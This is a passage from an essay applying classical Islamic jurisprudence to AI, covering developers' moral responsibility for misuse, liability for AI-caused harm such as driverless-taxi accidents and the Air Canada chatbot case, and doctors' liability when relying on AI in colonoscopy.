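Al-Shatibi cites the hadiths about bad practices and Adam's son for his rule that performing a cause counts as performing its effect. The inviter wanted strangers to listen to him, so each theft is a success for him. This answers the objection that his guilt should not depend on how many of them listen, but the answer is much weaker for a developer who never wanted anyone to misuse his system.

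### What the texts require

The people in Qur'an 16:25 and 29:13 invited others to do wrong. Adam's son set an example without inviting anyone, and the hadith assigns him a "share" of later murders, which may be less than the burden of an inviter, who bears the full equivalent of his followers' sins. In every case, other people went on to commit the wrong. Selling a general tool is not obviously an invitation or an example. Advertising it for cheating is an invitation, and a profit dial like the one in the die-roll experiments arguably is too.

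The role of knowledge is harder to determine, because in 16:25 God speaks of people misled "without knowledge". Al-Qurtubi applies the phrase to the misleaders, who did not realise what sin they were incurring and would have stopped if they had. On this reading, a developer cannot excuse himself by saying he never thought of his work as a religious matter. But not knowing that a program commits fraud is different from not knowing that fraud is a sin, and al-Qurtubi's comment does not make an honest mistake of fact a sin.

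A person can also be guilty of helping with a wrong he did not suggest. In 5:2 God tells believers to help one another in goodness and not in sin and aggression. Albada applies this to algorithms that spread vice, and holds that a programmer who works against the aims of the law sins in proportion to his knowledge and will. quran.is infers from 29:13 that someone who helps with a sin is as guilty as the person who commits it. That seems too strong, since the people in 29:13 did much more than help. The prohibition in 5:2 shows that helping is wrong, but not that the helper is as guilty as the sinner.

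### Grapes, iron and swords

Jurists worked out the limits of helping someone else sin by considering the sale of grapes to a winemaker. Grapes are lawful and good to eat, and the buyer commits the sin later, on his own.

Abu Hanifa allowed the sale of grape juice even to a man who the seller knows will make wine from it. In his view, the sin does not attach to the juice itself, because the buyer has to change it first. In *Is It Permissible to Sell Grapes to a Winemaker?*, Azam applies this to a honey seller whose customer has told him he makes mead, and says the seller may keep supplying him. In a similar Shi'i report on the hadith website Thaqalayn, the imam Ja'far al-Sadiq sees no harm in selling juice to someone who turns it into something unlawful, because the juice is lawful when sold.

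Abu Yusuf and al-Shaybani again disagreed with their teacher Abu Hanifa and disapproved of the sale. *Fiqh of Contemporary Transactions* reports that Sufyan al-Thawri, an eighth-century jurist, allowed it on the ground that God has permitted trade (2:275), while the Hanbalis and most scholars forbid it. It acknowledges that the only hadith explicitly against such sales is disputed. Much of the case against them therefore rests on general texts like 5:2.

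The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Ibn Qudama, a Hanbali, forbids the sale only if the seller knows what the buyer intends, from his words or clear signs. If the buyer makes both vinegar and wine and does not say which he intends to make, the sale is valid.

Hanafi jurists are stricter about weapons. They disapprove of selling arms to people known to be fighting in a civil war, because the buyer can use them to sin without altering them. They do not object to selling iron, which a smith must first make into a weapon, or to selling arms to a townsman not known to be fighting. Ibn Jibrin, a modern Saudi scholar, forbids selling weapons to highway robbers, since this gives them the power to kill.

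The Hanafi test depends on how much the buyer still has to do to commit the sin. A library of image-processing code is like iron, while a program that puts a named woman's face into a pornographic video is more like a sword, even if its maker calls it a general editing tool. Language models complicate the test because a user can get a fraudulent letter by typing one sentence, which leaves little of the work to the wrongdoer. As systems do more of the work, Abu Hanifa's reason for leniency applies to fewer of them.

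### Blocking the means

Jurists also forbid some lawful acts because of what they can lead to, a doctrine known as *sadd al-dhara'i'*, or blocking the means. The usual proof text is Quran 6:108, where God forbids believers to insult idols because the idolaters might insult God in return. The Malikis use the doctrine most widely, and the Shafi'is are wary of it.

Al-Qarafi, a Maliki, notes that all jurists block some means to harm, such as putting poison in people's food or digging a well in a public path. No jurist bans growing vines for fear of wine, or living next door to others for fear of adultery. They disagree about the cases in between. Al-Shatibi sorts means by how likely they are to cause harm. He holds that selling weapons to an enemy, or grapes to a winemaker, probably leads to harm, and distinguishes these sales from acts that rarely do.

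The example of the vines makes it hard to use this doctrine against general-purpose AI. A grower may plant grapes even if he is certain that some of the country's crop will become wine, because he does not know which grapes will and most people eat theirs. But al-Shatibi's scale measures only how likely harm is, not how severe it would be. A system that helps one user in a million to poison a reservoir would count as rarely harmful, and few people would find that reassuring. Another principle of Islamic law can help by taking severity into account. Reem Ali, who teaches Islamic law at the University of Sadat City in Egypt, invokes the maxim that when two harms conflict, people should accept the lighter one, and says that the dangers of combat robots must be weighed against their expected benefits.

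### Four developers

A developer who builds for a forbidden purpose is the easiest to judge. Reem Ali relies on a hadith in which the Prophet cursed ten people in connection with wine, including the presser, the carrier, the seller and the buyer. She applies it to designing and producing AI for forbidden ends, such as games that make players bow to an idol. Al-Sindi, a commentator she quotes, explains that the presser is cursed for being the presser, so each person answers for his own part. An engineer who writes only the payment page of a card-stealing program, knowing what it is for, is therefore responsible even if the theft happens elsewhere in the code. If he also promotes the program, his guilt grows with every user, according to the hadith on bad practices.

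A developer who ignores a known risk is harder to classify. Suppose the firm that makes the benefits software knows that it counts family loans as income but sells it anyway, to a manager who is unaware of the problem. If the firm's guilt only equaled its users' guilt, the firm would have none, because the manager is innocent. Texts about misleading people into sin do not fit a harm caused through someone who has not sinned.

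Al-Ghazali discusses such a harm in writing about counterfeit money. He quotes a saying that spending one bad dirham is worse than stealing a hundred. A theft ends once it is done, but the coin may circulate for a century or two after the spender dies, and he is answerable for the losses it causes until it perishes. Most of the people who pass it on presumably think it is good. Al-Ghazali connects this with the hadith about starting a bad practice, but here the burden includes the victims' losses as well as the followers' wrongs. By this reasoning, the firm's responsible staff would answer for every family wrongly refused, whether or not anyone at the office was at fault.

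Al-Ghazali adds that warning the recipient is not always enough. If a man knowingly accepts a bad coin, he probably means to pass it on to someone who doesn't know it is bad. Reem Ali requires makers to disclose the risks of their systems and to prevent expected harm by limiting what the systems can do. Al-Ghazali's example suggests why a developer needs to do both. An office may read the warning about loans, decide that the savings are worth the risk, and not tell the applicants.

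A developer who releases a general tool that others misuse can cite Ibn Qudama's case of the buyer whose intentions are in doubt, as well as Abu Hanifa. He knows that some users will write fraudulent letters but not which ones, and the user's guilt is beyond dispute. Albada says that a user who spies on people is not excused by the fact that the program supplied the means, since he decided to use it that way and nobody forced him.

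The developer's position changes when he learns about a particular user. Ibn Jibrin was asked about letting a flat to a young man who looks dissolute. He answered that the owner may do it but must stipulate that the tenant will not shelter wrongdoers. If the tenant breaks this condition, the owner may evict him and keep the rent. A company that runs its model on its own computers is in a similar position, because it can set terms of use and close accounts. If it sees hundreds of fraudulent letters coming from one account and does nothing, on the Hanbali view it is knowingly helping the user. A developer who publishes a model for anyone to download is more like the grape seller, because he no longer controls what he has handed over. He has fewer chances to learn about misuse afterwards, but he chose to release the model this way, so he has more reason to think about misuse beforehand.

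The fourth developer is surprised by a harm nobody foresaw. Verse 33:5 excuses his mistake, and al-Shatibi holds that rare harms do not make an act unlawful. Whether the developer must still pay for the damage is a matter of liability. But he is innocent only if he looked for possible harms. Al-Ghazali requires merchants to learn to recognise bad coins, and holds that one who passes a bad coin in ignorance sins by neglecting to learn. By the same reasoning, ignorance is a good defence for a firm that tested its software on people with irregular incomes, and a poor one for a firm that tested it only on salaried staff. Even the first firm loses this defence once it receives complaints about refused loans. If it then carries on as before, it is in the position of the developer who ignores a known risk.

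### Repentance after release

Jurists usually ask a penitent to stop the sin, regret it and resolve not to repeat it. If he has wronged someone, he must also restore what he owes. A developer who stops distributing a program cannot stop people from using the copies they have already downloaded.

Al-Qurtubi says in his commentary on the two brothers that everyone agrees Adam does not bear a share of all later forbidden eating, because he repented and God forgave him. The hadith on Adam's son might suggest otherwise, since Adam was the first to eat what God had forbidden. Al-Qurtubi adds that Adam ate out of forgetfulness. Repentance can therefore end an initiator's responsibility for what others go on to do.

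Some Hanbalis are said to have been harsher on preachers of heresy and to have rejected their repentance because of the people they had already misled. Sefaria's *Derekh Chayyim*, a commentary on a tractate of the Mishnah, quotes a comparable Jewish teaching that someone who causes many people to sin is not given enough time to repent. In *Straying*, a collection of Shi'i hadith, 'Ali says that a man who misleads his followers both in his lifetime and after his death is among the people most hateful to God.

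Most jurists accept the repentance but ask for more than private regret. In 2:159–160, God curses people who conceal what He has revealed, except those who repent, put things right and make the truth clear. Ibn al-Qayyim, a student of Ibn Taymiyya, concludes that a preacher of heresy must say openly that what he taught was false. For a developer, this would mean publishing the fault, telling the offices that bought the software, and helping them find the people it refused. Quietly correcting the next version would help future applicants but not those already refused.

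Al-Shatibi discusses the archer who regrets his shot alongside a man who repents of a heresy after spreading it. He reports disagreement over whether such a person remains in sin until the harm is over. Unlike the archer, a developer can often still do something, for instance by releasing a tool that detects the program's output or giving banks what they need to block it. If he can, he has less right than the archer to say his part is over. Al-Ghazali advised a man who received a bad coin to throw it down a well so that nobody else could spend it. The developer cannot do this with copies on other people's computers, but he can destroy his own and tell everyone how to recognise the rest.

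## Who must pay when an AI system causes harm?

A developer may look honestly for faults, find none, and so be innocent before God when his system hurts someone. He may still have to pay, because compensation in Islamic law is meant to make up for the victim's loss, not to punish the person who pays.

Children are the clearest case. The Majalla is the civil code that Ottoman jurists drew up from Hanafi law between 1869 and 1876. Under it, if a four-year-old pulls a neighbour's television off its stand, the child must pay for it out of his own property (article 916). If he has none, the neighbour may have to wait until he does, and the guardian owes nothing. An adult must also pay if he slips and falls on someone's goods (913), or destroys someone else's property thinking it is his own (914).

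Software has no property, so the rule about children cannot simply carry over. Jurists ask instead which human being caused the harm, and how.

### Direct and indirect causers

The Majalla opens with ninety-nine maxims. In the *Ottoman Civil Code*, an English version based on C. A. Hooper's translation, the ones that matter most here come to this:

- Someone who does a harmful act himself must make good the loss, even if he did not intend it (92).
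- Someone who is only the cause of such an act owes nothing unless he acted intentionally (93).
- If one person does the act and another is its cause, the doer pays (90). The code's example is a well that A digs in the public road. If B makes C's animal fall into it, B pays and A does not.

Jurists call the doer the *mubashir* and the person who is only a cause the *mutasabbib*. The code's later book on damage, posted online as *wrongful appropriation and destruction terms of islamic jurisprudence*, illustrates the difference with a hanging lamp (888). A man who cuts the cord destroys it directly but is only the indirect cause of the lamp breaking.

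Under article 924, a causer's liability depends on whether he had any justification for his act. A man who digs in the public road without permission must pay for an animal that falls in, though he presumably hoped none would. If he digs on his own land, he owes nothing. Article 924 is a better guide than article 93, which read alone would seem to excuse most AI developers, since hardly any of them intend an accident. Article 93 is one of the maxims, and the drafters warned that these were not enough to support a judgment without more explicit authority. A developer who sells a car without testing its brakes had no right to do so, and his lack of intent to harm does not excuse him.

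The person who directly causes a loss does not always pay for it either. If witnesses retract their testimony after a court has relied on it, the judgment stands and the witnesses compensate the losing party (80). The judge gave the order that caused the loss, but he acted properly on their testimony.

Modern Arab codes still use the distinction, and its terms are disputed. Under Omani law, the direct doer pays without further condition. Al-Sarayrah (2025) considers whether Oman and Jordan should also require the act to be wrongful, because people often cause harm while exercising a legal right.

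### The sword and the whale

In December 2025, Jordan's fatwa department published *Liability for Errors Resulting from Artificial Intelligence* (Farhan, 2025), an article, not a fatwa, by one of its muftis. It begins with the case of a company that programs a self-driving car, which then kills someone. Farhan calls the machine the direct perpetrator, but notes that its makers built it to imitate human decisions. He draws on old cases in which one person sets up a death and someone or something else completes it.

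In the first case, a man throws another from a height, and a third cuts the falling victim in two with a sword. The fall would probably have killed the victim, but the swordsman is liable because he killed him first and can be held legally responsible. In the second case, a man throws another into water deep enough to drown him, and a whale swallows the victim. The thrower is liable because a whale cannot bear legal responsibility.

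Farhan compares the machine to the whale because neither has taklif or legal capacity. If he is right, a company cannot avoid liability by treating its software like the swordsman, as an agent responsible for its own acts.

The comparison is less useful for deciding which of the people involved must pay. The thrower acts alone, whereas a car has a maker, an owner and perhaps a passenger. He has also done something terrible before the whale arrives. Ibn Qudama considers a milder case, in which a man is thrown into shallow water and a crocodile or a whale takes him. The thrower must pay but does not face retaliation, because throwing someone into shallow water does not usually kill. Even this thrower is a wrongdoer, though, and a firm that puts a carefully tested car on the road is not. The whale case shows that a wrongdoer is still liable when a creature without capacity causes the death,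 but it does not show that people who did nothing wrong must pay.

The Hanafis disagreed about a milder case, in which a man opens his neighbour's cage and the bird flies off. Abu Hanifa and Abu Yusuf excused him because the bird left of its own accord. Al-Shaybani held him liable, and the Majalla follows al-Shaybani (art. 922). The man had no right to open the cage, so here too the person who pays has done something wrong.

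Farhan finds punishment for AI errors unclear but compensation "clear and unproblematic". He quotes a rule in the Jordanian Civil Code that anyone who harms another, even someone who lacks discernment, must compensate the victim. He infers that the operator or the programmer pays because the machine is a mere tool, though earlier in the article he says it is not a mere tool in the usual sense. The same rule covers children, and in the Majalla's version the child pays and the guardian does not. To make the operator liable under this rule, Farhan must also claim that the machine's acts are the operator's own. He leaves open whether the operator or the programmer should pay.

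### Three views of the machine

Farhan also cites the maxim that an injury done by an animal carries no liability, from a hadith that al-Bukhari and Muslim both include. The maxim applies only when the animal acts by itself. Someone who rides, drives or leads the animal may have to pay, and so may someone who hits, pokes or frightens it.

The Majalla gives more detailed rules. A man who sees his cow eating a neighbour's crop and does nothing must pay, and so must the owner of a goring bull who lets it loose after being warned (929). Anyone who turns an animal loose on the public highway is liable for any injury it causes (935). But a rider who cannot control his horse because it ignores the bit owes nothing (937).

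Someone has usually switched an AI system on and given it work, so few systems resemble a stray animal, whose victims would get no compensation. Two papers for the International Islamic Fiqh Academy's 2025 session in Doha, by Ahmad al-Haddad of the United Arab Emirates and al-Hasan Jara of Benin, therefore compare AI to an animal that someone is riding. According to Ashaari and colleagues, both conclude that the owner or operator must pay.

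AbuTaleb and colleagues reject such comparisons. They deny that software can be a causer of either kind, and they argue that its unpredictability does not make it like a child who breaks something in a shop or a trained dog that does damage by accident. Designers can constrain software with measures such as guardrails, certainty thresholds and verification. On their account, most harm comes from companies that release immature or opaque systems into dangerous settings, often for speed or profit.

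This worry is reasonable, because a company would gladly accept either comparison. A child's guardian owes nothing, and usually neither does the owner of an animal that acts by itself. But the rules on bulls and loose animals make people liable for failing to use the control they had, which is close to what the Yaqeen paper proposes. The claim about designers also needs a limit, because the same paper concedes that the creators of large language models cannot fully explain why a model gives a particular response. An engineer cannot list every object a self-driving car will fail to recognise, but he can cap its speed at fifty kilometres an hour and decide where it may drive.

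Muhammad Nuh al-Qudah of Jordan takes a third view in another Doha paper, on mistaken fatwas. Al-Qudah calls AI a merely technical cause and the human being the direct doer in law, and holds that whoever controls and benefits from the technology must bear the harm. The Majalla has similar maxims, under which a person who enjoys a thing must put up with its disadvantages (87).

All three writers hold that humans must pay, but their disagreement about the machine affects whether the operator owes anything when everyone has been careful. An operator who counts as the direct doer must pay even without fault, like the adult who slipped, while one who is only a cause may owe nothing, like the man who dug a well on his own land.

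### Air Canada's chatbot

Farhan's example from practice is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, Canada. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling, but linked to a page that contradicted this. Moffatt bought two flights for $1,630.36 and applied for the reduction, but did not receive it.

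Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was just part of the website and that the company was responsible for all the information there. It also saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a website against another.

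The tribunal found that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care that its chatbot was accurate, and awarded Moffatt damages for negligent misrepresentation. Farhan writes that the court ordered the company to follow a policy that did not exist, but the tribunal did not enforce the chatbot's promise. The damages were $650.88, the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the reduced fares would have cost. Interest and fees brought the total to $812.02.

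A Hanafi judge could reach a similar result, since a party who misleads the other in a contract of exchange must compensate them for the loss. But the case is little help with autonomous systems, because Air Canada's own page showed that the chatbot was wrong. That made carelessness easy to find, so nobody had to decide who pays when there was no carelessness.

### A driverless taxi kills a pedestrian

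*Autonomous Vehicles and Tortious Liability* suggests that existing tort rules are unsuitable for self-driving cars, but Ashaari and colleagues conclude from the Doha papers that the old rules on compensation need no new theory. Varying the facts of a single accident is a fair way to test these views. *Legal liability for self-driving car accidents* (2024) sorts such accidents by whether the owner, the manufacturer, the programmer, an outsider or the AI caused them, and the cases here follow much the same division.

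A firm runs driverless taxis that it bought from a manufacturer. A taxi with a passenger inside hits a street vendor who is crossing with a cart, killing the vendor and wrecking the cart. The Majalla covers the damage to the cart. It does not deal with injuries to persons, as Stanford Law School's *Civil Responsibility* (2018), a study of Iraqi law, points out, so the death falls under the classical law of blood money. Under that law, too, jurists ask who did the act and who only caused it.

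| What went wrong | If the operator is the direct doer | If the people are only causers | If the parties share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody was careless | Operator | Nobody, under article 924, though Farhan would charge the operator or programmer | Maker and operator, or a fund |
| The maker skipped tests | Operator, who then claims from the maker | Maker | Maker, perhaps with the operator |
| The operator ignored a warning | Operator | Operator | Operator, perhaps with the maker |
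| The passenger used an override | Passenger | Passenger | Passenger, perhaps with the maker |
| A stranger tampered with the car | Stranger | Stranger | Stranger, and the operator if its security was poor |

In the first version of the case, nobody was careless, because low sun on a wet road produced a glare that no reasonable test would have included. The firm's position is closer to that of an owner who turned an animal loose on the highway than to that of the rider whose horse ignored the bit, the comparison the firm might prefer. The rider was in the saddle trying to hold the horse, while the firm sent its car out with no one driving it. The operator should therefore probably pay, even on the view that people are only causers. It is less clear what AbuTaleb and colleagues would conclude. They accept that a direct doer pays even for an act that was not forbidden, but their reasons for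 making companies pay are about negligence, and this firm was not negligent.

Suppose that the maker never tested the car around pedestrians at dusk. Read literally, article 90 puts the whole cost on the operator if he is the direct doer, and the maker pays nothing. That seems wrong when the operator bought the car in good faith. The Yaqeen paper allows an exception where the harm cannot rationally be traced to the direct doer. The case of the retracting witnesses supports this, since the judge who relied on them did not pay. At Doha, Sa'd al-Khathlan of Saudi Arabia held the manufacturer responsible for technical defects and the owner or operator responsible for careless use.

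That division is fair between the two companies but hard on the vendor's family, who would have to prove a defect in code they have never seen. A rule in the Majalla would help them. If one man wrongfully takes something and a second man takes it from him and loses it, the owner may claim from either, and the first can recover from the second (910). By analogy, the family could claim from the taxi firm, which could then pursue the manufacturer and at least question its engineers.

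In the third version, a shopkeeper had told the firm that its cars were slow to brake at that crossing. This resembles the case of the leaning wall in article 928 of the Majalla. If the wall falls, its owner must pay for the damage only if someone entitled to warn him had done so and he had time to pull it down. Anyone may give the warning when a wall threatens a public road, so the shopkeeper's complaint is enough and the operator must pay on every view.

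The passenger only gave an address, and under the Majalla responsibility for an act falls on the person who does it, not the person who orders it, unless the order involves compulsion (89). The passenger becomes the doer if he presses an override that sends the car through the crossing. He would also be more like a rider if the car were his own and its software only assisted him. Farhan cites an American count of 392 crashes and six deaths linked to self-driving systems. Those numbers match the regulator's 2022 figures for driver-assistance features, which still require the person at the wheel to drive.

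If a stranger takes over the steering and aims the car at the vendor, he has committed murder with the car as his weapon. Farhan reports a paper in which Najla Barakat of Assiut University allows retaliation against the person controlling such a machine, as if it were a knife in his hand. If the stranger only switched off a sensor for amusement, he is like the man who cut the lamp cord, and he pays because he had no right to touch the sensor. Similarly, Hanafi jurists hold that if a man pokes someone else's horse and it kicks a passer-by, he is liable and the rider is not. But if the firm noticed the dead sensor and sent the car out anyway, the firm is liable because of its own later decision (925).

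Ashaari and colleagues compare the layered responsibility that Lal al-Din proposed at Doha to strict liability or shared accountability in modern law. A court would still have to decide how much each party owes. Suppose the blood money is 100,000 dollars, the maker skipped the tests, and the operator ignored the shopkeeper. Classical jurists divide the blood money for an accidental killing equally among those who caused it together, so each company would owe 50,000. Ahmad Hilal al-Shaykh, in another Doha paper, would consider each party's degree of control and intention, so a judge might charge the maker 80,000 and the operator 20,000. The second method seems fairer, but it requires more evidence about each company's conduct.

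None of this helps the family if the stranger disappears or the taxi firm goes bankrupt. A law could make every maker and operator pay into a common fund, much as the 'aqila shares the cost of a relative's accident. The Al-Azhar study, *Liability for Harm Resulting from the Use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, extends liability to manufacturers, programmers and operators only if the elements of liability are present and someone has proved actual damage. A fund could compensate the family for the damage without requiring the other elements of liability.

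An AI system could not perform the expiation that the Qur'an requires for an accidental killing. Farhan asks who owes this expiation when a self-driving car kills someone, but does not answer. The Hanafis require it of someone who kills directly but not of someone who only causes a death, while the Shafi'is require it of both. If the operator is considered the direct killer, someone at the taxi firm may have to fast as expiation. The firm cannot fast, and the jurists who discuss these cars have not said which employee should.

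## Who answers when a doctor relies on AI?

Unlike the street vendor, who never agreed to let the driverless taxi near him, a patient agrees to treatment because he believes the doctor is skilled. Jurists built their rules about medical harm around the patient's permission and the doctor's skill.

In a hadith that Abu Dawud and Ibn Majah both record, the Prophet says that whoever practises medicine without being known for it is liable. Abu Dawud noted that only one transmitter had passed it on and that he did not know whether it was sound, but jurists widely adopted the rule. They also held that a qualified practitioner owes nothing, even if the patient dies, as long as the patient or his guardian gave permission and the practitioner followed the accepted procedure without carelessness.

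### The launderer and the surgeon

According to *Medical Liability in Medieval Islamic Law and Practice* (2023), Hanafi law makes hired workers pay for damage they do while handling a customer's goods, but exempts doctors if they have permission and follow accepted procedure. Two medieval fatwas from Balkh and Kirman applied these conditions in much the same way.

Jurists usually contrast the surgeon with a launderer who tears a robe while beating it clean. The launderer owes for the robe even if he beat it in the normal way. Al-Marghinani, a Hanafi jurist who died in 1197, explains the difference by what each man can know beforehand. The launderer can judge the strength of the cloth, so his contract can fairly require him to clean it without damage. A surgeon cannot know how well a body will bear a wound, so his contract cannot require a good outcome. *Tanggungjawab Perubatan dalam Pembedahan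 yang Dibantu Robot Menurut Perspektif Etika Islam* (Yunos, Wan Saifuddin et al., 2025), a Malay-language study of robot-assisted surgery, cites a similar argument from the later Hanafi Ibn Nujaym, that the contract obliges the surgeon to do the work, so he owes nothing if he stays within the usual limits.

Al-Marghinani's reasoning protects a doctor from liability when a patient's body reacts unpredictably, but it protects him less when software fails. The maker can test software on thousands of old scans before any patient depends on it, so software is more like the cloth than the body.

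Ibn al-Qayyim distinguishes two mistakes that a skilled doctor can make. If his hand slips, he or his relatives must pay. If he judges the case wrongly and prescribes a drug that kills the patient, his relatives pay the blood money on one view, and the public treasury pays it on the other. Ibn al-Qayyim takes both views from Ahmad ibn Hanbal's rulings on the mistakes of rulers and judges.

### Ghaly's four forms of liability

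*AI and Healthcare Ethics* (Ghaly, El Akoum and colleagues, 2024), a report for the World Innovation Summit for Health in Qatar, keeps the classical conditions: God must permit the treatment, the patient must consent, and the doctor must be competent, which now requires a medical degree and a state licence. Yunos and colleagues go further and would punish an unlicensed robotic surgeon even if the operation succeeds.

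Ghaly and colleagues doubt that the treating doctor should always be solely accountable. Ghaly's handbook chapter, *Islamic ethico-legal perspectives on medical accountability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2024), adds three other forms of liability to the doctor's own: joint liability of the medical team, corporate liability of the institution that licenses the tool, and liability of the developers.

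If only the doctor is liable, the patient knows whom to claim from and the doctor has a strong reason to check the software. But developers may escape liability altogether, as Ghaly and colleagues warn, and doctors may avoid good tools. In *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, a consultant psychiatrist expects to be liable as the clinician of record and finds nothing in Jordanian law about the liability of the hospital or the software company. The psychiatrist compares AI-assisted decisions to "standing on sand".

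Team liability suits a hospital where one person enters the data and another reads the result. In the modern rulings that Ghaly and colleagues describe, each member answers for his own mistakes, and a leader who guides the team badly shares liability with the others. Liability still requires a mistake, so a patient has no claim if the whole team was careful.

Corporate liability is the biggest change. Ghaly and colleagues suggest that if a licensed device injures someone, liability may fall on the licensing authority rather than the doctor, and they link this to a concept of corporate liability that the International Islamic Fiqh Academy has endorsed. A public body can afford to pay and can demand evidence from the maker. Ibn al-Qayyim's view that the treasury may pay for a doctor's honest misjudgment gives the proposal some classical support. But a regulator that had to pay for every injury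 might refuse useful tools, and doctors and makers would have less reason to be careful. *Liability for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (2024), a secular chapter in the same handbook, considers hospitals instead. Hospitals seem the better choice for most errors, since they pick the software, train the staff and can see how well the software works on their own patients.

Holding developers liable places responsibility on the people who could have fixed the fault. Jurists traditionally held a doctor accountable for using a faulty tool, but Ghaly and colleagues think that the autonomy of AI devices may shift liability to the designers if the design was wrong, or to data scientists if they left unjustified bias in the data. Autonomy is a doubtful reason for this, because earlier in the same report they say that a system's independence from its designers makes it hard to hold them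 responsible. The maker's conduct before release is a firmer basis. Yunos and colleagues hold manufacturers responsible for defects in design, and for giving adequate warnings, training doctors, and providing a database of possible malfunctions. A patient would have the same trouble proving a defect as the street vendor's family.

Ghaly and colleagues expect collective or corporate liability to fit AI-enabled medicine best. They urge policymakers in Qatar and the surrounding region to create a legal framework for collective liability and to require doctors to tell patients when they use AI.

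### One missed cancer

A man has a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. Software draws a box around anything in the picture that looks like a growth and labels it suspicious or harmless. The doctor leaves a small early cancer in place, and two years later it has spread.

The old rules fit this case awkwardly even without the software, because the doctor has not cut or poisoned anyone. In another version of the hadith on unqualified practitioners, a transmitter comments that the rule concerns cutting veins, lancing and cautery, not describing a remedy. Yunos and colleagues also require actual harm before anyone owes compensation, so the man would have to show that removing the growth would have helped him. A jurist could reply that the doctor contracted to examine the bowel properly and did not. If the man can prove all this, the question is whether the doctor followed accepted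 procedure.

Suppose the software correctly draws a box around a cancer and labels it suspicious. The doctor agrees with the label but thinks the box refers to a larger growth beside the cancer, and he removes that growth instead. His mistake is close to a slip of the hand, and he is liable. Ghaly and colleagues count proficient use of medical devices as part of a doctor's competence, so accepted procedure now includes reading the screen correctly. If the hospital never trained him, or the maker's boxes were ambiguous, they may share the liability.

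If software labels a cancer harmless and a doctor therefore leaves it, his responsibility depends on what a careful colleague would have done with the same picture and no label. If she would have removed the growth, he stopped using his own judgment and the label does not excuse him. If she would also have left it, he made at most an honest misjudgment, and the patient should seek compensation from the developer, the hospital or a public fund.

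The doctor might argue that following licensed software is itself accepted procedure. *Artificial intelligence in healthcare* describes a similar defence in Italian law, which excuses a doctor who causes harm through inexperience if he followed guidelines that fit the case. The article treats following an algorithm as very different, because nobody knows the steps that led to its output. The distinction seems right, since other doctors can read and criticise a guideline, whereas the software's label is only a verdict on one growth. The defence is even weaker if the hospital never approved the software, in which case Ghaly and colleagues hold the doctor accountable.

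**The doctor overrides a correct tool.** The software flags the cancer as suspicious, but the doctor takes it for a fold in the bowel wall and moves on. Overriding the software cannot be negligent in itself, because these systems raise false alarms and a doctor who removed everything they flagged would injure people needlessly. Accepted procedure is presumably to look again, perhaps from another angle, and to record why he disagreed. He made an honest misjudgment if he did this and the growth really did look like a fold, but he was careless if he dismissed the warning at a glance.

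Ghaly and colleagues allow doctors to depart from established standards if a respectable minority of the profession shares their view. This would protect a doctor who belongs to a recognised school of thought about small growths, but not one who departed from the standard because he was in a hurry. A court also has to avoid judging a doctor by what was learned two years later. Doctors interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* already worry about the legal risk of disagreeing with an AI. If courts punished every mistaken override, doctors would learn to agree with the software even when it was wrong.

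When software labels a cancer harmless without giving a reason, the doctor cannot see how it reached that result. Ghaly and colleagues hold that this does not make the doctor ignorant in the jurists' sense, because humans in general cannot access the reason. He must still assess how well the system works and tell the patient about its benefits, risks and limits.

Doctors can sensibly use software that gives no reasons, since they have long prescribed drugs that work for reasons nobody understands. But without a reason, a doctor cannot tell whether a particular growth is one of the cases where the software fails. He has to rely on how it performed on similar patients, and Ghaly and colleagues point out that a system trained on European data may do worse in the Middle East. Accepted procedure therefore includes asking whom the makers tested it on. Ghaly and colleagues hold the doctor liable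 if the device was unlicensed and he did not inform the patient properly. If the patient knew that the doctor lacked expertise with it and agreed anyway, the older disagreement about unqualified practitioners applies. Most jurists make such a practitioner pay, but some excuse him because he deceived nobody.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

In the second and third variants, the doctor needs to be able to judge the growth without the software, and he might lose this skill by using it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for such a loss at four Polish centres that introduced detection software in late 2021. The centres were in a trial in which the software came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the researchers could compare colonoscopies done without AI in about the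 three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. The same 19 doctors performed them, and each had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The main measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer). It fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The drop remained significant after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

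The study was observational, however, and the two periods differed in other ways. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of procedures, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no data on how long each inspection took. The fall was largest at the two centres that had started with the highest rates, which could be regression to the mean. Doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, so they may not have been missing more of the most dangerous growths.

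*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of lost skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) have since reported a trial in Norway in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. In the trial, 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI software, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% of examinations in the three phases, with no significant change. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software, but without it they were not significantly better than at the start.

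Both results may be right, since the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using the software. Even if so, Polish patients seen on days without AI might have received worse care.

### Staying competent

A licence shows that a doctor was competent when he received it. If the Polish result holds up, he could later fall below the accepted standard on days without the software, and neither he nor his patients would know.

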